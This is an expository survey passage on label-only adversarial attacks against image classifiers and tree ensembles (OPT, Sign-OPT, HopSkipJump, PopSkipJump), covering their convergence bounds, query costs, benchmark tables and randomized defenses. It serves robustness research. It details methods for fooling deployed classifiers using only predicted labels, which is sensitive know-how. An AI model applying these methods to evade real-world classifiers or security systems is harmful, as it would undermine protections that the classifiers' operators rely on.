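Cheng and colleagues compared the two attacks on 50 ImageNet photographs with random targets and a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The maximum in the $\ell_\infty$ norm makes $g$ harder to minimize, so they replaced $g$ with a smoother loss that penalizes only the part of each change above the limit. With a limit of 0.3, both attacks always succeeded, but OPT averaged 167,080 queries and the older attack 436,561. With a limit of 0.15 and at most a million queries, OPT succeeded on 90 percent of the images and the older attack on 50 percent.

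### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Cheng and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of iterations. It assumes that $g$ has a finite minimum and is smooth, in the sense that its gradient changes by at most $L\,\|\theta - \theta'\|_2$ between any two directions. The spacing $\beta$ must be at most of order $\delta/(dL)$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $\delta$ is the accuracy the attacker wants. Each measurement of $g$ must have an error of at most order $\beta\delta^2$. Then after a number of iterations of order $d/\delta^2$,

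$$\frac{1}{N+1} \sum_{k=0}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla g(\theta_k)\|_2^2 \leq \delta^2.$$

The limit on the error in the distances depends on $\beta$ because the attacker divides by $\beta$, which magnifies that error. Binary search reaches this strict accuracy with only a logarithmic number of additional queries. If $g$ is continuous with bounded slopes but not smooth, the bound becomes $d^2/\delta^3$.

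Cheng and colleagues describe OPT as the first hard-label attack with a guaranteed convergence rate. Lowd and Meek had proved in 2005 that an attack could find a perturbation within any chosen factor of the minimum size, but only for linear classifiers. The OPT theorem covers curved boundaries, but its guarantee is weaker. The slope of $g$ becomes small on average, so the attack approaches a stationary point, where small turns of the ray do not change $g$ to first order. This point may not be the direction of the smallest perturbation.

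For example, suppose the desired class occupies everything to the right of the vertical line $x_1 = 10$, and also a disc of radius 1 centered at (0, 4). The attacker starts from the origin, so the nearest point of the desired class is (0, 3), at distance 3. If the first ray points 45 degrees upward, it misses the disc and meets the line at distance 14.1. Turning the ray downward shortens the distance until the ray is horizontal, where $g = 10$ and the slope is zero. The attack converges there, consistent with the theorem, but the resulting perturbation is more than three times as long as necessary.

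The theorem's assumptions are also hard to satisfy. Even in the linear toy problem, $g$ grows without limit as the ray turns parallel to the boundary and is infinite beyond that, so its gradient can't satisfy the condition for all directions. The guarantee can hold at best in a region around the current direction. For a CIFAR-10 image with $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, ignoring constant factors, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.00003, roughly 150 times smaller than the value in the experiments. The number of iterations would be about 300,000, more than the total number of queries OPT used on such an image. The theorem gives a reason to expect the method to make progress, but it doesn't explain the results Cheng and colleagues measured.

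Later work keeps the same objective but improves the convergence rate. Xu and colleagues add momentum by estimating the gradient at a direction slightly ahead of the current one, which they choose using earlier steps. They derive an $O(1/T^2)$ bound on the gap to the optimal value after $T$ iterations. Such bounds normally require a convex objective, but $g$ in the disc example isn't convex.

### Where $g$ jumps

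Cheng and colleagues call $g$ "usually continuous", meaning that turning the ray slightly usually changes the distance only slightly. They plot $g$ for a circular boundary, a small neural network and a set of decision trees, and it is continuous in all three plots.

The function $g$ isn't continuous in the disc example. As the ray turns upward from 45 degrees, it meets the line farther away, until at 75.5 degrees it touches the edge of the disc and $g$ drops from almost 40 to 3.87. This jump can occur even when the scores are continuous, because the ray grazes a curved region. It also keeps the attacker from finding the disc, because at every angle between 0 and 75.5 degrees, reducing $g$ means turning back toward the horizontal.

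Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, work out when $g$ is well behaved. Write $S(\theta, \lambda)$ for the margin at distance $\lambda$ along $\theta$. If the margin has continuous derivatives, the classifier gets the original image right, and the margin has a nonzero slope along the ray where it first reaches zero, then $g$ is differentiable and

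$$\nabla g(\theta) = -\frac{\nabla_\theta S(\theta, \lambda)}{\partial S / \partial \lambda}, \qquad \lambda = g(\theta).$$

The margin along a grazing ray rises to zero and falls again, so its slope at the point of contact is zero and the formula fails. Ma and colleagues consider the need for a nonzero slope a weak restriction, which generally holds unless someone constructs a function to violate it. That is fair for a single random ray, which almost never grazes the boundary, but an attacker who keeps turning the ray can pass through a grazing direction on the way from one region to another, as the disc example shows.

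An attacker with a substitute network can also use the formula to get an additional direction to try, by computing the numerator from that network's gradient. Ma and colleagues attacked ResNet-101, an ImageNet network, and report a mean $\ell_2$ distance after 10,000 queries of 4.75 without substitutes, 2.16 with one and 1.61 with five.

A ray can also cross the boundary several times. In the disc example, a ray at 76 degrees enters the disc at distance 3.63, leaves it at 4.13, and meets the line at 41.3. With a coarse step of 0.5, the eighth query lands inside the disc and binary search finds the first crossing. With a step of 1.5, the attacker queries at 3 and 4.5, misses the disc, and eventually measures 41.3. Binary search between 0 and 50 without a coarse search also misses the disc, because it begins at 25, where the label is still the original one, and then continues only in the farther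 half.

For this reason, Cheng and colleagues say that binary search alone works only in a small local region. The 1 percent steps keep the attacker in such a region, but the attacker then follows one crossing and may overlook a nearer one. If the ray turns just out of the disc, the attacker needs about 235 outward steps of 1 percent to find the line. These errors make the perturbation longer than necessary, but it is still valid because the search returns a point where the attacker has already seen the desired label.

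A more basic obstacle is that the loss is infinite in any direction that doesn't lead to an adversarial example. According to *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021), it can be hard to find a direction that does when the model is complex. Attacks usually avoid this problem by starting with the direction toward an image that already has the desired label, which also limits how far the coarse search has to go.

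### Comparison with the Boundary Attack and a white-box attack

Cheng and colleagues tested untargeted OPT on 100 randomly chosen images from each of three datasets. They compared it with the Boundary Attack and the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. All three always found an adversarial example, so only the distance and the number of queries differ. These are the averages for CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

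| Attack | CIFAR-10 $\ell_2$ | CIFAR-10 queries | ImageNet $\ell_2$ | ImageNet queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, shorter run | 0.1575 | 123,879 | 5.98 | 123,407 |
| Boundary Attack, longer run | 0.1501 | 220,144 | 3.77 | 260,797 |
| OPT, short run | 0.2050 | 40,941 | 6.98 | 71,100 |
| OPT, medium run | 0.1625 | 77,327 | 4.71 | 127,086 |
| OPT, long run | 0.1451 | 133,662 | 3.11 | 237,342 |
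| Carlini-Wagner (white-box) | 0.1012 | – | 1.94 | – |

On CIFAR-10, the long OPT run ended 3 percent closer to the original than the long Boundary Attack run and used 39 percent fewer queries. The median distances, 0.1344 and 0.1359, are almost equal, so the gain is mainly in queries. On ImageNet, the two attacks used about the same number of queries, but OPT's distance was 18 percent smaller on average and 26 percent smaller in the median.

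Cheng and colleagues report that OPT needs three to four times fewer queries than the Boundary Attack, which fits their results on digits better than those on photographs. On MNIST, OPT reached a distance of 1.049 with 51,683 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 1.109 after 143,357. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack did better, with a distance of 0.2213 after about 141,000 queries, compared with 0.2369 for OPT.

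Random search explains very little of OPT's success. Cheng and colleagues tried 300,000 random directions on each CIFAR-10 image and found the decision boundary within a distance of 0.15 for only 10 percent of the images. On ImageNet, none of 480,000 random directions reached the boundary within a distance of 3.11.

The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack still did clearly better, with OPT's average distance 43 percent longer on CIFAR-10 and 61 percent longer on ImageNet. This seems to contradict Brendel and colleagues' earlier finding that the Boundary Attack matched or beat Carlini-Wagner. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes the distance plus a constant times a loss. Brendel and colleagues used a single constant, whereas Cheng and colleagues searched for the best one for each image. OPT has no such constant because $g$ is itself the distance.

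These gaps hardly affect whether people notice the perturbation. A distance of 0.1451, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about two-thirds of one brightness step. But the gaps matter to an evaluator who wants to find the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, because overestimating that distance makes a model look more robust than it is.

### Local minima and decision trees

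Part of the gap comes from local minima rather than from the lack of scores. In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) attacked a single MNIST digit from about 400 random starting points using Sign-OPT, a variant that minimizes the same $g$ but replaces most binary searches with one query each. The final distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, while those of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack were mostly between 1.41 and 1.47. Depending on its starting point, Sign-OPT could therefore do better or worse than the white-box attack.

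Xiao and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the OPT paper, then ran the attack from many starting directions together, regularly dropping the worst and drawing new ones that resembled the best. With 30 starts on MNIST, this lowered the average distance from 1.07 to 0.91 but took ten times as many queries. Comparing this result with the 0.96 average from a single Carlini-Wagner run favors the label-only attack, because the same procedure also lowered Carlini-Wagner's average to 0.91.

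Local minima are a bigger problem with decision trees. Since $g$ depends only on labels, OPT works on gradient-boosted trees without modification. On HIGGS, a physics dataset with two classes, Cheng and colleagues attacked a model of 255 trees and got an average distance of 0.346 after 4,229 queries and 0.170 after 29,598. On MNIST, the distance was 0.55 after 32,230 queries, about half what OPT needed on a neural network for the same task, although the trees were almost as accurate (98.09 percent against the network's 99.5).

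*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) had already shown that boosted trees and random forests are extremely easy to fool, although Cheng and colleagues say that OPT revealed the vulnerability of boosted trees for the first time. The 2015 paper used one exact and one approximate algorithm, both of which need to know the trees. OPT's contribution was to attack them using only predicted labels. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) then used OPT to compare ordinary boosted trees with ones trained to resist attack.

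Cheng and colleagues claim that $g$ stays continuous for tree models. This is true of their plotted example but not in general, because the boundary of a tree model consists of flat steps, and a few thresholds are enough to make $g$ jump. Suppose a point belongs to the desired class if $x_1 \geq 4$, or if $x_1 \geq 2$ and $x_2 \leq 1$. A ray from the origin through the corner (2, 1) reaches the class at distance 2.24. A slightly steeper ray passes above the corner and reaches the class only near (4, 2), at distance 4.47.

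The steps can also stop an attack before it finds the smallest perturbation. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, describe boundaries on which every path to a better point first leads farther from the original input, so a method that accepts only improvements gets stuck. For an MNIST model with 200 trees per class, they computed the smallest possible $\ell_\infty$ perturbation with an exact solver. Sign-OPT's perturbation was 13.93 times as large as this minimum, while that of their own attack, which uses the structure of the trees and changes the outcome of one tree at a time, was 2.07 times as large.

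On HIGGS, Xiao and colleagues used restarts and resampling to cut OPT's average distance from 0.169 to 0.103, so a single run had overestimated the model's robustness by at least 64 percent on average. The distance found by any label-only attack is an upper limit on the smallest adversarial perturbation, and for trees it can be far above the true minimum.

Restarts multiply a number of queries that is already high. In *RayS*, Chen and Gu (2020) attribute the high number to three compounding factors: each distance takes a binary search, each gradient takes several distances, and noise in the gradient makes many steps necessary. Much of this precision is unnecessary if the attacker only wants to know which of two directions has the shorter distance to the boundary, because one query along the new direction, at the old distance, is enough to find out.

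## 2019 to 2021: one label as the sign of a slope

Sign-OPT (Cheng et al., 2019) minimizes the same distance to the boundary, $g(\theta)$, as OPT, but the attacker measures only whether $g$ rises or falls when the ray turns, not by how much.

### One query at the old distance

Suppose the attacker has measured $g(\theta)$ and wants to try a slightly different direction, $\theta + \epsilon u$, where $u$ is a random Gaussian vector. The attacker goes the old distance along the new direction and queries the point there. If the point has the desired label, the new ray has already crossed the boundary, so $g$ has fallen. If it still has the original label, the boundary is farther away and $g$ has risen. In symbols,

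$$\operatorname{sign}\big(g(\theta + \epsilon u) - g(\theta)\big) = -\phi\left(x_0 + g(\theta)\,\frac{\theta + \epsilon u}{\|\theta + \epsilon u\|_2}\right).$$

The rule can fail if the new ray enters the desired region early and leaves it again before the old distance.

In the toy classifier with margin $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$, the distance from the origin to the boundary along (1, 0) is 3.333. Going the same distance along (1, 0.005) gives a margin of 0.067, so the label changes and $g$ is smaller in that direction. Along (1, −0.005) the margin is −0.067, so the label stays the same and $g$ is larger. Each comparison takes one query, whereas OPT needed eight to measure the new distance to within 0.001.

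The attacker repeats the test for $Q$ random directions and adds them up with their signs:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{Q} \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \operatorname{sign}\big(g(\theta + \epsilon u_q) - g(\theta)\big)\, u_q, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \hat g.$$

At (1, 0) in the toy problem, the true gradient is (0, −4.44), so the sign for each draw is the opposite of the sign of $u_2$. The first coordinate of the sum averages to zero because $u_1$ is independent of the sign of $u_2$. The second coordinate is the average of $-|u_2|$, about −0.80. The estimate therefore points in the gradient's direction, but its length would be 0.80 however steep $g$ was, so the attacker has to find the step size $\eta$ by trial. The attacker then measures $g$ once by binary search at the new direction.

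Cheng and colleagues also tried a variant called SVM-OPT, after the support vector machine, a method that separates two groups of points with a plane. Each answer $y_q = \pm 1$ restricts the gradient to one side of the plane perpendicular to $u_q$. SVM-OPT takes the shortest vector $z$ that agrees with all the answers:

$$\min_z\ z^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_q\, z^\top u_q \geq 1 \ \text{ for all } q.$$

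(The paper prints the constraint as $z^\top u_q \geq y_q$, which would not force $z^\top u_q$ to be negative when $y_q = -1$.) The two versions performed almost identically in every setting. This makes sense for images, where $Q = 200$ directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If they were exactly perpendicular and equally long, the solution would be a multiple of the simple sum $\sum_q y_q u_q$.

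### What the bound covers, and the measured saving

The convergence theorem for Sign-OPT assumes that $g$ is smooth and has bounded slopes, and that the noise in the gradient estimates is symmetric with a single peak. After $T$ iterations with suitably small steps,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla g(\theta)\|_2 = O\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt T} + \frac{d}{\sqrt Q}\right).$$

The second term doesn't shrink as $T$ grows. On a CIFAR-10 image with $Q = 200$ it is about 217, ignoring constants, and reducing it to 1 would take $Q = d^2$, or 9.4 million queries per step. The theorem for OPT was stronger in this respect, since more iterations could make its bound as small as desired. The second term doesn't seem to matter in practice, because Cheng and colleagues found that $Q$ affected the attack's speed but not its final result.

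They report that Sign-OPT needs 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. These are average $\ell_2$ distances for untargeted attacks on 100 images per dataset:

| Attack | MNIST, 4,000 queries | MNIST, 14,000 | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | CIFAR-10, 12,000 | ImageNet, 30,000 | ImageNet, 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4.24 | 2.13 | 3.12 | 0.78 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| OPT | 3.65 | 1.76 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
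| Sign-OPT | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

On each dataset, Sign-OPT did better with the smaller budget than OPT did with the larger one, which alone implies that it needs at least three to five times fewer queries. Other comparisons support the larger figures. On ImageNet, Sign-OPT's median distance fell below 3.0 within 30,000 queries, while the other attacks needed more than 200,000. In targeted attacks on MNIST, Sign-OPT took about 12,000 queries to match the distance of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, while the others took more than 120,000.

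Sign-OPT's advantage is smaller at the start. After 4,000 queries on ImageNet, its average distance was 23.19, while a version of the Boundary Attack that favors low-frequency noise had reached 16.69. That attack then stalled at about 13.

Sign-OPT also ended closer to the original image than the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, at a distance of 0.13 compared with 0.25. But Carlini-Wagner had averaged 0.10 in the OPT experiments a year earlier, on what appears to be the same network, so it probably performed far below its best in this comparison.

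Most of the reduction in queries comes from the one-query test. When Cheng and colleagues measured $g$ by binary search and kept only the signs of the resulting gradient, the attack was inefficient. With single queries in place of the binary searches, the same method needed far fewer queries. Sign-OPT was still somewhat better because it keeps the relative sizes of the coordinates of each $u_q$.

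### HopSkipJump's three steps

HopSkipJumpAttack, which Chen and colleagues published slightly earlier in 2019, applies a similar idea directly to images. As in the Boundary Attack, the attacker starts with an image that already has the desired label. Each iteration $t$ has three steps.

1. The attacker runs a binary search on the line between the current image and the original $x^\star$, and stops at a point $x_t$ that is very close to the boundary but still has the desired label.
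2. The attacker draws $B$ random vectors $u_b$ of length 1, queries the points $x_t + \delta u_b$ for a small $\delta$, and averages the vectors with their labels as signs:
$$\widetilde{\nabla S} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b.$$
3. The attacker moves from $x_t$ along this average, at first by $\|x_t - x^\star\|_2 / \sqrt t$, and halves the step until the new image has the desired label. The binary search of the next iteration then brings the image back toward the original.

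The average in the second step works because the margin is zero on the boundary. For small $\delta$, $S(x_t + \delta u) \approx \delta\, \nabla S \cdot u$, so the label gives the sign of the margin's slope along $u$. Losing the desired label shows that the margin falls in that direction, so the attacker can also use the steps that the Boundary Attack discards.

In the toy problem, an attacker who starts at (4, 0) first finds the boundary at (3.33, 0). With a perfect estimate, the step of length 3.33 along (0.6, 0.8) leads to (5.33, 2.67), which is farther from the origin. But the line from there back to the origin crosses the boundary at (2, 1), only 2.24 from the origin. The next iteration ends at a distance of 2.08, close to the minimum of 2.

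Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump estimate closely related vectors. Ma and colleagues derived a formula showing that the gradient of $g$ is a negative multiple of the part of $\nabla S$ perpendicular to the ray. At (1, 0) in the toy problem, that part is (0, 4), and the gradient of $g$ is (0, −4.44).

Chen and colleagues prove that the iteration converges when it uses the true gradient, the classifier has two classes and the margin is smooth. The perturbed image approaches a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. As with OPT, this need not be the boundary point nearest the original. The proof covers steps of length $\|x_t - x^\star\|_2\, t^{-q}$ with $q$ strictly between 1/2 and 1, which excludes the attack's own choice of $q = 1/2$. That choice still worked best among the step-size rules they tried on CIFAR-10.

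### Errors from curvature and from missing the boundary

With labels in place of the true gradient, the estimate has a bias that depends on $\delta$. Suppose $x_t$ is exactly on the boundary and the gradient of $S$ changes by at most $L\,\|x - y\|_2$ between any two nearby points. Then curvature changes $S(x_t + \delta u)$ by at most $L\delta^2/2$, which can reverse the label only if $|\nabla S \cdot u| < L\delta/2$. These are the vectors almost parallel to the boundary, and they form a thin band around the sphere. By bounding the share of vectors in the band, Chen and colleagues obtain

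$$\cos \angle\big(\mathbb{E}[\widetilde{\nabla S}],\, \nabla S\big) \geq 1 - \frac{9 L^2 \delta^2 d^2}{8\, \|\nabla S\|_2^2}.$$

The bias disappears as $\delta$ goes to zero. The attack uses $\delta = D/d$, where $D$ is the distance between the original and the image before the binary search. The right side then becomes $1 - \frac{9}{8}(LD/\|\nabla S\|_2)^2$, which is positive only if $LD$ is less than about 0.94 times the length of the gradient. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee when the boundary is strongly curved or the starting image is distant.

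Making $\delta$ much smaller causes a different problem, because the binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. If the remaining gap is large compared with the noise, all the queried points have the same label. In $d$ dimensions, a random vector of length $\delta$ has a typical component of only $\delta/\sqrt d$ along the gradient, which is $D/d^{3/2}$ here. Chen and colleagues stop the search when the remaining interval is also $D/d^{3/2}$ long, so the gap is at most one standard deviation of the noise along the gradient. This takes about 18 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 26 on an ImageNet photograph.

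Even so, the labels can be uneven. At a gap of one standard deviation, 84 percent of the queried points have the desired label and the average of $\phi$ is 0.68. This constant part contains no information about the gradient, but it multiplies every random vector and adds noise. The attack therefore subtracts the average label $\bar\phi$ as a baseline:

$$\widehat{\nabla S} = \frac{1}{B - 1} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \big(\phi(x_t + \delta u_b) - \bar\phi\big)\, u_b.$$

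In this example, the baseline removes almost half of the variance in the directions perpendicular to the gradient. Chen and colleagues prove that it helps whenever the expected label differs from zero by more than an amount of order $1/\sqrt B$, or about 0.1 for 100 queries. On a CIFAR-10 network, they compared the estimates with the true gradient for values of $\delta$ from a hundredth to a hundred times their choice. Their choice gave the highest average cosine similarity, and the baseline helped most when $\delta$ was badly chosen.

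### How far the queries go

Chen and colleagues gave all attacks the same starting images and compared the median $\ell_2$ distances on ResNet networks:

| Task | Boundary Attack, 5,000 queries | OPT, 5,000 | HopSkipJump, 5,000 | HopSkipJump, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 5.91 | 4.76 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
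| ImageNet, targeted | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A second version of the attack minimizes the $\ell_\infty$ norm by stepping along the sign of each coordinate of the estimate. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, it kept every change within 8 brightness steps for around 70 percent of the images, a result that took the Boundary Attack 20,000 queries.

Targeted attacks on ImageNet still take many queries, and HopSkipJump had not converged after 25,000. Chen and colleagues describe HopSkipJump as comparable to white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but they compare their untargeted attack with targeted white-box attacks, which have a harder task. On CIFAR-10, where the comparison is fair, targeted HopSkipJump matched the Carlini-Wagner distance of 0.33 with 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

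The attack also works on models without a gradient. Chen and colleagues turned every pixel of handwritten digits black or white, with the cutoff at half brightness, and classified the results with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 with 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000.

In Cheng and colleagues' own tests, HopSkipJump was a little faster than Sign-OPT at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and sometimes found a smaller perturbation. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 on a Vision Transformer, a newer type of image network, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump led by 37.8 to 51.1 after 1,000 queries and trailed by 5.64 to 4.57 after 10,000. (Their Sign-OPT uses perpendicular random directions.)

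Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to a larger variance in HopSkipJump's estimate, although both attacks get one label from each random direction. A larger variance would also explain the results late in the attack better than the early ones. A more likely reason for Sign-OPT's slow start is that it first measures the distance along 100 random directions. In Ma and colleagues' targeted attacks, where all methods started from the same image, Sign-OPT was already ahead after 1,000 queries.

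### How accurate an average of signs is

In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) derived a formula for the cosine between such an estimate and the true gradient. Suppose the attacker is at a point on a flat stretch of the boundary and draws $n$ Gaussian vectors, which have almost the same length in high dimensions. If the coordinates are rotated so that the first axis points along the gradient, the label $y_i$ of the $i$-th query is the sign of $u_{i1}$, the first coordinate of its vector.

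The first coordinate of the average is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i u_{i1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |u_{i1}|$. For large $n$ it approaches

$$a = \mathbb{E}\,|u_{i1}| = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80.$$

The other $d - 1$ coordinates are pure noise. The label depends only on $u_{i1}$, so multiplying $u_{ij}$ by it leaves a standard normal number, and the average of $n$ such numbers has variance $1/n$. Together, the squares of these coordinates add up to about $(d-1)/n$. The cosine is the first coordinate divided by the length of the whole vector:

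$$\cos \approx \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + (d-1)/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{d-1}{n a^2}}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of queries needed for a given cosine $C$:

$$n \approx \frac{C^2}{1 - C^2} \cdot \frac{d-1}{a^2}.$$

Reaching a cosine of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) takes about 1,600 queries for a CIFAR-10 image with $d = 3{,}072$ and about 79,000 for an ImageNet photograph with $d = 150{,}528$. The number of queries grows in proportion to the dimension. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* cites this difficulty with high-dimensional images, especially under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, as the reason later attacks searched over patterns of signs instead of estimating gradients.

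The attacks themselves use much less accurate estimates. HopSkipJump uses $100\sqrt t$ queries in iteration $t$, so its first estimate, from 100 queries, has a cosine of about 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. More accurate estimates don't clearly help. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied the number of queries per iteration by up to five, each iteration made more progress, but the distance after a given total number of queries stayed about the same.

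The formula also applies when the attacker's point is not exactly on the boundary. If its distance from the boundary is $k$ standard deviations of the noise along the gradient, then $a = \sqrt{2/\pi}\, e^{-k^2/2}$. At $k = 1$, the largest distance that HopSkipJump's binary search allows, the attack needs 2.7 times as many queries to reach the same cosine as it would on the boundary. Subtracting the baseline reduces this to about 1.5 times.

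### What the missing magnitudes are worth

Suppose the attacker could measure the slope along each random vector, and not only its sign, and used the same average. The slope is $u_{i1}$ up to a constant factor, which doesn't affect the angle. The first coordinate of the average then approaches $\mathbb{E}[u_{i1}^2] = 1$. The products $u_{i1}u_{ij}$ in the other coordinates have mean zero and variance 1, as before, so the formula for the cosine is the same but with $a = 1$.

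For the same cosine, the ratio of the two numbers of queries is

$$\frac{n_{\text{labels}}}{n_{\text{slopes}}} = \frac{1}{2/\pi} = \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57.$$

On CIFAR-10, estimating the gradient to a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the true gradient takes about 1,020 real-valued slopes or 1,600 labels. At the decision boundary, an attack that gets only the sign of each slope therefore needs just 57 percent more queries than one that also gets the magnitude.

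This explains much of Sign-OPT's saving. OPT runs a binary search to find each real-valued slope, which is only as useful as 1.57 labels. If each search takes between 8 and 16 queries, replacing it with single labels should reduce the number of queries by a factor of 5 to 10. The formula gives a cosine of 0.20 for Sign-OPT's 200 labels on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with about 0.08 for the 20 slopes that OPT measures with a similar or larger number of queries.

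The factor $\pi/2$ applies only to this kind of averaging, which wastes information when the slopes are exact. Exact slopes along $d$ independent directions give $d$ linear equations, which can be solved exactly for the $d$ coordinates of the gradient. On CIFAR-10 that takes 3,072 slopes. Averaging the same slopes gives a cosine of 0.71 with the true gradient, and reaching 0.99 by averaging labels would take about 238,000 queries.

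Choosing perpendicular directions also improves the result for labels, but by less. For $q$ such directions, Ma and colleagues derived an expected cosine close to $\sqrt{2q/(\pi d)}$ in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, a full set of 3,072 labels gives 0.80, while the exact slopes would give 1. The difference hardly matters when an attacker can make only a few hundred queries per step, because both methods then cover a small part of the space.

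### When labels are noisy

All of these attacks assume that the classifier returns the same label for the same input, but the averaged estimate tolerates some errors. If each $\phi$ is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, then $a$ is multiplied by $1 - 2\epsilon$, so an error rate of 5 percent raises the number of queries needed by about 23 percent.

Binary search is much more fragile. In the toy problem, the attacker searches between the origin and (4, 0) and first queries (2, 0), which has the original label. If the classifier wrongly returns the desired label, the attacker discards the half that contains the boundary at 3.33. Even if every later answer is correct, the search ends just short of (2, 0), at a point that doesn't have the desired label. Small random changes to that point don't change its label, so the resulting gradient estimate contains no information. HopSkipJump uses about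 15 queries per search on a handwritten digit. With an error rate of 5 percent, a search of that length contains at least one error more than half of the time.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced the binary search with a statistical one in PopSkipJump, a probabilistic version of HopSkipJump. Let $x$ run from 0 at the current adversarial image to 1 at the original. They model the probability that the classifier returns the original class as an S-shaped curve:

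$$p(x) = \epsilon + (1 - 2\epsilon)\,\sigma\big(s(x - z)\big), \qquad \sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4v}}.$$

Here $z$ is the position of the boundary, $s$ is the steepness of the curve and $\epsilon$ is an error rate that remains even far from the boundary. An infinite $s$ with $\epsilon = 0$ describes an ordinary classifier without noise. The output probabilities of two networks, plotted along actual search lines, roughly followed the shape of the curve.

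The attacker starts by treating all combinations of $z$, $s$ and $\epsilon$ on a grid as equally likely. The attacker then calculates how much information each possible query is expected to give about the three parameters, makes the most informative one, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeats. When the noise is low, this procedure behaves like ordinary binary search.

The estimated parameters also determine how many queries the attacker needs to estimate the gradient. The attacker computes the cosine that HopSkipJump would reach on a noiseless classifier, calculates $a$ for the estimated curve, and solves the formula above for $n$. Every ten queries or so, the attacker checks whether ten more search queries would save more than ten gradient queries, and ends the search if they would not.

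Where the curve is gentle, a small random step hardly changes the probability of either label. If the random steps have a standard deviation of $\beta$ along the gradient, measured as a fraction of the search line's length, then $a \approx 2s\beta$ when there are no other errors. PopSkipJump therefore uses much longer random steps than HopSkipJump, about 1,700 times as long on CIFAR-10, which makes $\beta = 0.01$. HopSkipJump's bias bound gives no guarantee at that length, but the longer steps made no significant difference to the results on noiseless networks. The boundaries are evidently much flatter than the theorem's worst case.

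To test both attacks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced a fixed share of a digit classifier's labels with random other labels. They measured the median $\ell_2$ perturbation on 500 MNIST images, divided by $\sqrt d$:

| Random labels | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 (14,270 queries) | 0.006 (12,844) | 0.005 (38,532) |
| 5% | 0.006 (17,856) | 0.022 (13,333) | 0.007 (42,009) |
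| 10% | 0.006 (17,931) | 0.036 (13,108) | 0.013 (40,813) |

With 5 percent random labels, HopSkipJump's perturbation nearly quadrupled, while PopSkipJump's stayed the same, though the attack needed 25 percent more queries. Making each query three times and taking the majority label removed most of the increase at both 5 and 10 percent noise, but at 10 percent the perturbation was still more than twice as large as without noise. The Boundary Attack did worst, with a perturbation more than thirty times as large at 5 percent.

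### Randomized defenses

Some defenders add randomness on purpose. Chen and colleagues had already used HopSkipJump to attack a digit classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each input. The attack became unstable because its binary search couldn't locate the boundary reliably. After they made the search coarser, the attack succeeded on 82 percent of the images within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.3, using 2,000 queries.

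Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against three randomized defenses: switching off random parts of the network (dropout), adding Gaussian noise to the input, and randomly cropping and resizing it. They also tested it on a classifier that draws its label at random according to its output probabilities. For each type and level of noise, PopSkipJump made about as much progress per iteration as HopSkipJump on the same network without the defense. They conclude that these defenses add almost no robustness against label-only attacks.

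That conclusion is about the size of the perturbation, not the number of queries needed to find it. At high noise levels, the attack could need a million queries for one image, because each gradient estimate takes many more queries than on a noiseless classifier. The formula for $a$ gives a factor of about 1,600 when $\beta = 0.01$ and $s = 1$, a value of $s$ that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues consider typical when labels are drawn from a network's probabilities. Such a defense is still a serious obstacle for an attacker who pays for each query or faces a query limit.

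Repeating every HopSkipJump query and taking the majority label required even more queries, by several orders of magnitude. HopSkipJump's tiny random steps caused much of this gap, which narrowed greatly when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gave both attacks the longer steps.

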